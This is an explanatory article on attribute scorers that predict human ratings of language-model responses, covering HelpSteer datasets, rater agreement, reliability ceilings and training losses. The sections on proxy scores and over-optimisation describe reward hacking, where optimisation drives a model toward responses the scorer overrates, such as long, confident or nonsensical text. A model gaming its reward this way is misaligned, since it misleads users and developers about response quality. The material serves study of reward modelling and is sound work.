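# Scoring Model Responses with Predicted Human Ratings: How Well Attribute Scorers Track Human Judgement

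## What an attribute scorer does and why it is only a proxy

An attribute scorer is a machine-learning model that predicts how people would rate a language model's response to a user's request (the prompt). It takes the prompt and one response as input and outputs a number for each of several qualities, or attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness or humour. Researchers train the scorer on responses that people have already rated, then use its predictions in place of human ratings for responses that nobody has rated.

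An invented case shows what goes in and what comes out. A user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Response A reads: "Cold makes the starch in bread crystallise again, and that firms the crumb. Keep the loaf at room temperature, or freeze it." Response B reads: "Great question! Fridges are very dry inside, so they pull the water out of the bread until it turns hard. Wrap the loaf tightly, put it on the top shelf, and it will stay soft for much longer!" Response B is longer and friendlier, and it gets the main cause wrong, since bread goes stale in the cold even inside a sealed bag. A scorer working on a scale from 0 to 4 might return these values:

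| Attribute | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Correctness | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Coherence | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Complexity | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Verbosity | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The scale and the five attributes come from a set of rated responses that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA presented in *HelpSteer*. Correctness there covers completeness as well as factual accuracy, and coherence means clarity and self-consistency. Complexity runs from language a child can follow to the language of an expert. Verbosity is wordiness relative to what the prompt calls for, so a high score doesn't mean the response is better. The same response can score very differently on different attributes. In one example from the annotators' guidelines, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the response only copies the first sentence. Its ratings in the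 guidelines are 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence.

### From predicting text to learning from feedback

A language model is first trained to predict text, which does not make it a good assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large Llama model at this stage. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied the right name, then continued with text about executive orders and a treaty on plant varieties. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to sample prompts and the model trains to reproduce them word by word. This teaches the model the form of an answer but not how to tell a good response from a mediocre one, because it is trained to copy every example.

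*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers first gave GPT-3 supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt in another set, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. The reward model was a language model with its word-predicting output layer replaced by one that gives a single number. In the last stage, which used no human labels, the fine-tuned model wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. The contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

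A reward model is any learned model whose score is a target for training or selection. An attribute scorer becomes a reward model when a developer uses its score this way.

### Rating one response or choosing between two

InstructGPT's contractors compared responses with one another, whereas HelpSteer's annotators rated each response on its own. A comparison shows which response the evaluator preferred, but not by how much. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with a case in which evaluators always value one type of behaviour at 1, and value another at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. The second type is worth 4 on average, yet it loses most comparisons. Ratings record the size of the difference, but people find them harder to give and use the scale inconsistently.

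Ratings and direct choices can also disagree about which response is better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both independently for 500 pairs of responses. When they converted the ratings into choices, the two methods matched in 40.6% of pairs. Most of the mismatches, about 45% of all pairs, were cases where one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The methods named opposite winners in 14% of pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both named a winner.

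*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found much closer agreement when the same annotators rated two responses and then chose between them. The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. This is a favourable case, because the task encouraged consistency and the researchers had discarded the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, which shows that a five-point scale is too coarse to record every preference.

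A reward model trained on choices alone is a pairwise reward model, and it usually learns through the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a statistical model of paired comparisons. The loss is the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

loss = −log σ( r(prompt, chosen response) − r(prompt, rejected response) )

Here r is the model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the model in effect gives the chosen response a 50% chance of being preferred. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other response's.

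The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 points to every response to one prompt would leave it unchanged, and nothing in training fixes the level of the scores from one prompt to the next. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2* that a response with a score of 4 on one prompt therefore need not be better than a response with a score of 2 on another. This makes a pairwise reward model suited to within-prompt ranking, the ordering of several responses to one prompt. It is less suited to pooled selection, where a developer keeps the highest-scoring responses from a dataset that spans many prompts. An attribute scorer trains against the ratings themselves, usually by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual values, which ties its output to a common scale to the extent that the raters were consistent from prompt to prompt.

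### Why several attributes

In *SteerLM*, published in October 2023, Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced the idea of training a language model on several predicted attributes. They objected that learning from feedback treated human preference as one-dimensional, although people like a response for many reasons. With a single score, users cannot ask for more humour or less detail. A single score also treats more of an attribute as always better or always worse, but a video game writer may want a rude character. Their scorer predicted seven attributes, including quality, humour, creativity and toxicity, and they trained a language model to write responses to match the values a user set.

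*HelpSteer* added that a model trained only on raters' choices may learn to reward length itself if raters tend to prefer longer responses. Wang and colleagues reasoned that separate ratings for correctness and verbosity would show the model what made a response helpful. In the bread example, we can't tell from a preference for A whether the rater liked its accuracy or its brevity.

### What developers do with the scores

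A developer can run the scorer over a dataset without human ratings and label each response with the predicted values. Dong and colleagues did this for about 349,000 conversations and used the labels in attribute-conditioned fine-tuning, which trains a model to write a response given the prompt and a set of attribute values.

Filtering is simpler. The developer keeps the responses with high predicted scores and drops the rest. NVIDIA used a five-attribute scorer for quality filtering and ranking responses when it built Nemotron-4 340B, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024).

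Developers can also optimise for the scores. The simplest method is best-of-n, in which the developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Bansal and colleagues tried this with n = 64 on Alpaca, a small model. Human judges preferred Alpaca's ordinary responses to those of a stronger OpenAI model 33.9% of the time. The figure rose to 45.1% when a pairwise reward model picked the best of 64, and to 39.2% when a reward model trained on ratings did. Both reward models were trained on judgements from another AI system, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rather than from people. The pairwise model's advantage disappeared when the judges rated responses instead of choosing between them, so part of its lead came from the form of the test.

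Reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters, so that high-scoring responses become more likely from the start. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score to hold the model near its starting point:

objective = average score − β × KL divergence

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of how many times as likely each of the optimised model's responses has become, then averages over those responses. A value of zero means no change, and the number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000, so sampling 100 times as many responses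 increases the divergence only about fourfold.

These uses extend well beyond attribute scorers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists filtering, reranking and training among the current uses of reward models, along with automated evaluation and, increasingly, the control of AI agents.

### Three gaps between the score and quality

In each of these uses, the developer wants good responses but selects for high scores. A score optimised in place of human judgement is usually called a proxy score, and Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) express the gap as the true value of a response minus its proxy score. It is useful to separate the causes of this gap because they call for different remedies.

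Raters report what they think of a response, which may differ from how good it is. Someone who knows nothing about starch could easily give the wrong answer about the fridge a 4 for correctness. Casper and colleagues distinguish human approval from human benefit, and cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors. Raters can also mistake what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors who judged InstructGPT had not written the prompts and could only infer the intention behind them. A perfect predictor of such ratings would reproduce the raters' mistakes. Testing it against more ratings from similar people would not expose those mistakes, but testing it against ratings from better-informed people or against known facts might.

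An attribute scorer also predicts the ratings themselves imperfectly. In the InstructGPT work, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of contractors outside it with 69.6%. By this measure, the models predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would, which is a respectable result, although agreement between contractors was itself limited. Some of the error comes from disagreement among people that no scorer could predict from the text. The rest arises because many different rules fit the same ratings. If the helpful responses in the training data also tend to be long and confident, a scorer can do well on similar data by giving higher scores to long, confident responses. More ratings and more varied responses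 reduce this second kind of error, but they don't correct errors that the raters share.

The score for any one response is off by the raters' error plus the scorer's own error. Optimising for the score changes which responses these errors apply to, without adding a third kind. This matters because an accuracy figure describes the scorer only on responses like those in its test data. Best-of-n picks the response with the highest score, and the highest-scoring responses include some that the scorer overrates. Reinforcement learning can produce text unlike anything the raters saw. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes strong optimisation as a push into regions where the training data were thin and superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Casper and colleagues note that models trained without the KL penalty often ended up writing nonsense. High accuracy on familiar responses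 therefore does not guarantee a good result after training. Developers can limit the damage with the KL penalty, or by collecting fresh ratings on the new responses during training.

Measuring the effect of optimisation directly would take a great many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this stronger model, called a gold reward model, and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. This design lets researchers check a proxy on any response, even a very strange one, without collecting human ratings. But the gold model is itself a predictor of human choices, so this kind of experiment cannot detect a response that would have fooled people too.

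## The human ratings and how far raters agree

NVIDIA's researchers trained their attribute scorers on three sets of rated responses. Volunteers rated Open Assistant, and paid contractors rated HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. Only HelpSteer2 has published figures for how far its raters agreed. Those figures matter because rater agreement limits how accurate a scorer can appear when researchers test it against the ratings.

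### How people rated the responses

More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to Open Assistant, according to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023). They wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages in most conversations, and rated one another's messages. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 ratings. Under the settings published with the data, three people reviewed each reply.

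The volunteers used five-point scales between two opposites. The quality scale, from low to high, measured how well a message followed the project's guidelines, with factual accuracy and helpfulness mattering most. For the scale from serious to humorous, volunteers looked for sarcasm, wordplay or other humor. For creativity, they rated whether a reply took a unique or a straightforward approach to a problem. There was no five-point scale for toxicity, although NVIDIA's scorers later predicted it. The nearest equivalents were scales for rudeness and violence, and yes-or-no flags for hate speech and sexual content.

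NVIDIA created HelpSteer to fill gaps in Open Assistant, whose volunteers had contributed little on tasks with long reference texts, such as summarising. It hired about 200 contractors in the United States through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. After an English test and a training course that ended with 35 practice ratings, the contractors rated 37,120 responses, all written by one 43-billion-parameter model. Only one contractor rated each response, so agreement between raters can't be calculated from the dataset.

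For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had about 1,000 contractors rate responses, with at least three rating each one. If the first three ratings differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, two more people rated the response. Over 95% of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. The researchers removed prompts containing code because the contractors lacked the expertise to judge the answers. Each rater scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, to make the difference between the scores more meaningful. The final dataset contains 21,362 responses.

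HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 share a scale from 0 to 4, with a written definition for every point. In shortened form, the definitions for two of the attributes are:

| Rating | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Completely in the spirit of the request | Completely correct, with no necessary detail missing |
| 3 | Mostly what the user wanted, with room for improvement | Mostly accurate, with a little missing and nothing misleading |
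| 2 | Partly helpful, but misses the overall goal | A mix of correct and incorrect information |
| 1 | Mostly misses what the user wanted, but slightly usable | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete |
| 0 | Not useful at all | Completely wrong, or the task not attempted |

These definitions leave room for judgement, and the worked examples in the guidelines set conventions for some cases. In one HelpSteer2 example, the user asks for a "Yes or No" answer on whether a paragraph contains any religious comments. The reply "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, while the same answer in a full sentence gets a 3. A rater who prefers full sentences has to ignore that preference to follow the guidelines.

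### Agreement in HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which compares the gaps between raters with the gaps that chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure is the value expected from pairing one person's ratings with another's ratings of unrelated responses. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the differences, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

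| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The second row reflects several changes. The researchers and Scale AI clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, such as rating helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. They removed the ratings of people who consistently disagreed with others. Where a response had more than three ratings, they kept only the three closest together. For the last row, they also dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. Altogether, they discarded about half of the annotations.

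If five people rate a response 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4 for helpfulness, the dataset keeps only the three closest ratings, 3, 3 and 4. The response is then recorded as a good one on which raters agreed, with an average of 3.3 instead of the 2.2 that all five ratings would give. Clearer instructions probably explain part of the rise in kappa from 0.465 to 0.791, but keeping only the closest ratings would have raised kappa even if nobody had rated more carefully. The final figure therefore measures agreement among the kept ratings, and overstates how far people at large would agree.

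Two later studies worked with the individual ratings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, included the samples that the final filter had removed. They subtracted each person's helpfulness rating for one response from the same person's rating for the other, and treated the result as a preference. Kappa for these preferences was 0.389. Some of the drop from 0.791 comes from using differences, since a difference between two ratings contains the errors of both. In 24% of pairs, raters favoured different responses, at least one of them by 2 points or more.

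Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, estimated the reliability of a single helpfulness rating, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the responses. Their estimate was 0.48 across all raters, 0.62 when they compared one rater with the others, and 0.78 among the three raters kept for each response. The lowest and highest estimates are close to the first and last kappa values for helpfulness.

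Agreement on coherence stayed low throughout, partly because almost every response was coherent. The average coherence rating in HelpSteer2 is 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little variation between responses. A rough calculation from the spread of the published labels suggests that two raters typically differed by a little under one point on coherence, about the same as on helpfulness. Helpfulness ratings are spread more widely across the scale, so a gap of that size lowers agreement less.

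### Agreement on humour and creativity

Neither HelpSteer set has ratings for humour or creativity. Kilcher and colleagues report no agreement figures for any of Open Assistant's scales. They correlated the volunteers' flags for hate speech, sexual content and inappropriate messages with the output of an automatic toxicity detector, but this doesn't show how far the volunteers agreed with one another.

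Studies of humour suggest that agreement depends heavily on the question. *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2018) reports judgements of some 27,000 tweets by 1,271 people. Participants first judged whether a tweet was meant to be humorous and, if so, rated how funny it was from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.571 for whether a tweet was humorous but only 0.163 for how funny it was. Among the eleven most active participants, the figures were 0.635 and 0.264. The average funniness score was 1.35, so a narrow spread of scores may have lowered alpha for funniness, as with coherence.

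Raters still disagree after training. For *ExPUNations* (Sun, Narayan-Chen and colleagues, 2022), ten full-time annotators completed three pilot rounds before rating about 2,000 short texts, mostly puns. The average rank correlation between two annotators' funniness ratings was only 0.30. Kappa was 0.41 when the researchers compared each annotator with the majority, but the annotator's own rating probably counted toward that majority. A pun about heavy drinkers needing "a leave of absinthe" received ratings of 3, 4, 2, 1 and 2.

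Open Assistant's humour scale was closer to the first question about the tweets than to the second, because volunteers looked for jokes and wordplay in the message. Its ratings may therefore be more reliable than funniness ratings usually are. For the same reason, a high predicted humour score is a sign that a response contains a joke, which people may or may not find funny.

Neither of these humour studies measured creativity. Some evidence suggests that people can agree about qualities that sound subjective, at least when the quality is narrow. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested whether one language model could convey 1,200 concepts, including features of jokes and stories, to another. People showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled with. One such concept is "comic voice", which is much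 more specific than creativity in general.

### How agreement limits measured accuracy

When a scorer's prediction differs from a person's rating, the prediction may be wrong, or the rating may be unusual. A standard model from statistics separates the two. It assumes that each response has a true score, which is the average that a very large number of raters would give, and that each rating equals the true score plus an independent error. Reliability is then the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the true scores, and for a prediction made without knowledge of those errors:

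correlation with the rating = correlation with the true score × √reliability

Even a perfect prediction of the true score correlates with the ratings at only √reliability. *SCRIBE* (2026) applies the same rule to averages of several ratings and uses the result as a "human noise ceiling".

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's figures for single-rater reliability are 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.26 for coherence. A scorer's correlation with one person's ratings can be at most the square root of that reliability, which is 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.51 for coherence. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be almost the highest possible for coherence, but would leave a lot of room for improvement on helpfulness.

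Averaging several ratings raises the ceiling, because independent errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n ratings from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For three helpfulness ratings, this is 1.86 / 2.24, or 0.83, and the ceiling rises to 0.91. For three coherence ratings, it is 0.78 / 1.52, or 0.51, and the ceiling rises to 0.72. The same calculation for all five attributes gives:

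| Attribute | Reliability, one rater | Ceiling, one rater | Reliability, three raters | Ceiling, three raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Correctness | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Coherence | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Complexity | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Averaging several ratings helps the least reliable attributes most, although each further rating adds less than the one before. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) gives an extreme case. People rated how safe images looked, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.138. The ceiling was 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty.

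These ceilings are estimates. If the single-rater reliability of helpfulness is 0.48, the ceiling for one rating is 0.69, and if it is 0.78, the ceiling is 0.88. The higher ceiling applies to ratings kept after HelpSteer2's selection, so a scorer can reach a higher correlation with them than with ratings from new people.

The calculation also assumes that raters make their errors independently. If most raters share a false belief about why bread goes stale, their mistake becomes part of the true score and makes the ratings look more reliable.

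### Ratings compared with direct choices

After rating two responses separately, HelpSteer2's contractors chose between them, marking one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. Wang and colleagues didn't allow ties because they wanted raters to look for small differences. Raters could, however, declare both responses invalid.

Raw agreement on these choices, again measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.489. This is a little higher than the 0.389 Zhang and colleagues found for preferences calculated from the ratings, which suggests that asking raters to choose directly produces somewhat more consistent answers. The comparison is only approximate because the data were prepared differently. Keeping the three closest choices and dropping the pairs with the widest disagreement raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average choice rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

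The strength of a preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings between the two responses. Most "slightly better" preferences (58.0%) came with a one-point difference, and 93.4% of the strongest preferences came with a difference of 3 or 4 points. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the preferences with the ratings in 6,667 of the published pairs with a clear preference. The chosen response had the higher helpfulness rating in 5,494 pairs, the same rating in 1,052 and a lower one in 121. The two methods therefore rarely disagreed in this dataset, but the ratings were not detailed enough to separate the responses that tied.

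Bansal and colleagues, who collected ratings and choices independently, found far more contradictions. HelpSteer2 is therefore good evidence that one person's ratings and choices can agree, but weaker evidence that one group's ratings will predict another group's choices. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, concludes that ratings and choices capture related but distinct judgements.

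Asking raters to choose between two responses still leaves some bias. Contractors preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They also rated the second more helpful in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may have favoured the response they read last.

### Mistakes and differences in taste

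Two people may rate a response differently because one of them made a mistake, or because they want different things. In their survey, Xu and Jurgens distinguish random variation from systematic variation, which reflects stable differences between people that a model could in principle learn. Both are common. They cite research across four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time, which looks like carelessness or indecision. They also cite evidence that traits such as agreeableness are associated with more lenient ratings.

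Zhang and colleagues read pairs of responses on which raters had disagreed and identified likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. In the HelpSteer2 pairs they examined, different preferences about length contributed to 44% of disagreements and different preferences about formatting to 32%. Errors in the responses, which some raters may have missed or taken less seriously, contributed to 24%. Prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation contributed to 22%, as did aesthetic taste. Across HelpSteer2 and a second dataset, the researchers attribute over 75% of disagreements at least partly to factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. They inferred these causes from the text without asking the raters, and their own agreement on the HelpSteer2 pairs was moderate (kappa of 0.58). Even so, the results suggest that carelessness does not explain most disagreement.

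Averaging reduces the effect of raters' mistakes, as the Spearman–Brown formula shows, but it also hides differences in taste. If half the raters give a long, detailed answer a 4 and the other half give it a 1, its average is 2.5, the same as that of a mediocre answer rated 2 by half and 3 by the rest. Collecting more ratings would make the average more precise, but a scorer trained on it still couldn't learn that the first answer divides people. HelpSteer2's selection can also remove the smaller group's ratings before averaging. Wang and colleagues recognised that raters may differ because of individual preferences, and set the 2-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

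The "error" in a rating includes everything that separates one rater from the average, even consistent personal preferences. A scorer that predicts one value for everybody cannot capture those preferences, but a scorer with information about the individual rater could, and might then exceed the accuracy ceiling.

Who the raters were matters when a scorer predicts their average rating. In a survey of 270 Open Assistant contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. A few very active volunteers also supplied a large share of the data. Xu and Jurgens report that raters' backgrounds affect judgements of toxicity and offensive language in many studies, but that the effect is inconsistent for less socially sensitive tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. Raters' backgrounds are therefore likely to affect Open Assistant's rudeness ratings more than its correctness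 ratings. Collecting more ratings from similar volunteers would make the average more reliable but not more representative.

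## How a language model is trained to predict ratings

Researchers build an attribute scorer by training an ordinary language model to predict human ratings. The scorer can write the ratings as text, calculate one number per attribute, or predict how likely each rating is. This choice affects which errors training penalises most and what a score means when raters disagree.

### Writing the ratings as text

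SteerLM's scorer wrote its ratings as words and digits. Dong and colleagues chose seven of Open Assistant's 13 attributes, leaving out some, such as hate speech, because no user should be able to increase them. They converted each rating from a number between 0 and 1 to a whole number from 0 to 9, then joined the results into a line of text beginning, for example, "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". They trained a model with 43 billion parameters to generate the right line after each prompt and response.

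This design uses the same loss as any other text prediction:

loss = −Σ log P(next piece of the line | prompt, response, line so far)

If people rated the quality at 6 and the model gives the digit 6 a probability of 0.5, that digit adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct digit, so if the model puts half its probability on 6, the loss is the same whether the other half is on 5 or on 0, even though 5 is a much smaller mistake.

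The scorer rates a new response by generating the most likely digit for each attribute in turn. Each rating depends partly on the earlier ones, so a wrong digit for quality can also distort the rating for humour.

### Calculating one number per attribute

HelpSteer's scorer calculated its ratings directly. As a language model reads, it produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or part of a word). These models process text from left to right, so only the hidden state at the end can reflect the whole response. The scorer multiplies each number in that final list by a weight and adds up the results:

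predicted rating = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The hidden state h is the same for every attribute, but each attribute has its own weights w and constant b. This calculation is called a linear layer. In HelpSteer2, it turned the hidden state of the token that ends the response into five numbers. Training adjusts both the layer and the language model beneath it to reduce the squared error:

loss = average of (predicted rating − human rating)²

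An error of 2 points adds four times as much to this loss as an error of 1 point, so the loss takes the order of the ratings into account. A prediction can be a value between two ratings, such as 3.4, and the layer doesn't restrict it to the range from 0 to 4.

Training is short. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, a guide to the company's software, sets 317 steps of 128 responses each for HelpSteer2, enough for two passes through the training data. Wang and colleagues kept the version of the model with the lowest loss on ratings held back from training.

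The HelpSteer paper says only "we find [it] to work better" about the change from generating ratings as text to predicting them by regression, and it gives no figures for the comparison. Comparing SteerLM's results with HelpSteer's can't isolate the effect of this change, because HelpSteer also changed the language model, the rating scale and the training data. The claim is plausible because squared error uses the order of the ratings, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

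### Combining datasets with different attributes

Wang and colleagues trained HelpSteer's scorer on two datasets with different attributes. The scorer predicts nine ratings, four from Open Assistant (quality, toxicity, humour and creativity, rescaled to run from 0 to 4) and five from HelpSteer. They considered quality the closest equivalent of helpfulness but kept the two separate, which avoids assuming that a volunteer's 3 for quality means the same as a trained contractor's 3 for helpfulness.

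No response has all nine labels. NVIDIA's software marks each missing label with a placeholder value, −100, and leaves it out of the loss. For one response, the calculation is:

loss = sum of squared errors on the labelled attributes / number of labelled attributes

Suppose volunteers rated an Open Assistant reply 3 for quality, 0 for toxicity, 1 for humour and 1 for creativity, and the scorer predicted 2, 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.5, whatever the other five outputs are. If the researchers had filled in the missing ratings with zeros, the scorer would have been trained to rate every Open Assistant reply as unhelpful and incorrect.

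The reply still changes the shared language model, so it can affect predictions of helpfulness indirectly. However, the humour weights are trained only on Open Assistant. That data contains few summaries of long documents, so the scorer has little training data for predicting their humour. HelpSteer has many such summaries but no humour ratings, so it can't be used to check these predictions.

A scorer can also return numbers for attributes it never learned. In NVIDIA's guide, the scorer keeps nine outputs even when it is trained on HelpSteer2 alone, which leaves four of them without labels. NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward also lists nine outputs. A user therefore needs to check that a scorer was trained on humour ratings before relying on its humour score.

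### Why squared error pulls predictions towards the average

Suppose three people rate the helpfulness of a response 0, 4 and 4. If the scorer predicts 4, the average squared error is 16 / 3, or 5.33. The error is lowest, at 3.56, when the scorer predicts the mean of 2.67, a rating that nobody gave. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) objects that scorers that output a single number can reduce their loss by predicting something in between when opinion is split.

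The same thing happens when people agree but the scorer can't distinguish good responses from bad ones. For example, a set of confident answers about starch might be half right, each rated 4, and half wrong, each rated 1. If the scorer's hidden states don't separate the two groups, the best prediction for every answer is 2.5. A scorer with no useful information would do best by giving every response the average rating in the training data, which is 2.87 for helpfulness in HelpSteer2.

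Predictions are therefore less spread out than the ratings. For a scorer that minimises squared error, the standard deviation of the predictions equals that of the ratings multiplied by the correlation between predictions and ratings. Helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a standard deviation of 1.27, so predictions that correlated with them at 0.7 would have a standard deviation of 0.89, with fewer very high and very low values.

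### The mean and the likeliest rating

A scorer that writes digits can also report a mean. It assigns a probability to every digit before choosing one, so a developer can multiply each rating by its probability and add up the results. The mean and the likeliest rating lose different information:

| Ratings | Likeliest rating | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 4 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.89 |
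| 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 0.47 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 0 |

The first response has the same most likely rating as the third and the same mean as the second, so a reader cannot tell from either number that raters were divided on the first response.

The mean rating usually ranks responses better than the most likely rating. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four language models as judges, mostly on a scale from 1 to 9, and counted how often each judge favoured the response that people preferred. The mean was more accurate than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses one at a time without first explaining its reasoning, using the mean raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs, from 72.2% to 79.3%.

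Much of the advantage came from ties. Llama's most likely rating was the same for both responses in 35% of pairs, and the mean was higher for the right response in about 69% of those pairs. *TrustJudge* (2025) gives a formal version of the argument that two responses can have the same most likely score even when the other probabilities indicate a clear difference between them. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that scores calculated from all the probabilities usually did better than a single written score.

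These judges followed instructions and had not trained on the human ratings that an attribute scorer learns from, so the gain for a scorer like SteerLM's could be different. Still, the results suggest that regression may also have worked better in HelpSteer because it replaced the most likely rating with an estimate of the mean. Some of that benefit might have been available without changing the model.

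### A spread set by formula

Some methods need a probability for every rating, which a single prediction doesn't provide. HelpSteer2's researchers faced this problem with SteerLM 2.0, a method for training a language model to match chosen attribute values. Their solution was to turn each prediction into a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability between 0 and 1. They first divided the prediction by 4 to get a value r between 0 and 1, then set the two parameters of the curve:

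α = 24r and β = 24 − 24r

The mean of this distribution is r, so the prediction stays where it was. The standard deviation, converted back to rating points, is:

4 × √(r(1 − r) / 25) = 0.8 × √(r(1 − r))

For a predicted rating of 3 out of 4, r is 0.75, α is 18, β is 6 and the standard deviation is about 0.35 points. To get the probability of each rating, the researchers cut the curve into one section per rating. If the cuts fall halfway between ratings, a rating of 3 has a probability of 85.5%, a 2 has 8.6% and a 4 has 5.9%.

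The spread depends only on the prediction. It is widest, at 0.40 points, for a predicted 2, and falls to zero at both ends of the scale. If the scorer predicts 3 for two responses, both get the same spread, even if one resembles thousands of training examples and the other resembles none. If three people rate a response 0, 4 and 4, the formula starts from a prediction of 2.67, the mean. It then gives a 4 a probability of about 0.5% and a 0 a probability of less than one in a billion, although one of the three people chose 0.

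Wang and colleagues chose the number 24 because it matched the distribution of their training data, but they don't explain how they measured the match. For helpfulness, the resulting spread looks too narrow to cover the scorer's own errors. For its typical error to be 0.40 points, the scorer's predictions would need a correlation of about 0.95 with HelpSteer2's labels, which is almost the highest possible given how much the raters agreed, even among the ratings the researchers kept. A number smaller than 24 would widen the spread, but all responses with the same prediction would still have the same spread.

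### Learning the spread from data

Other scorers learn how far ratings are likely to vary for each response. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, did this for each attribute with a bell curve, described by a mean m and a standard deviation s. A common loss for fitting such a curve is:

loss = log s + (rating − m)² / (2s²)

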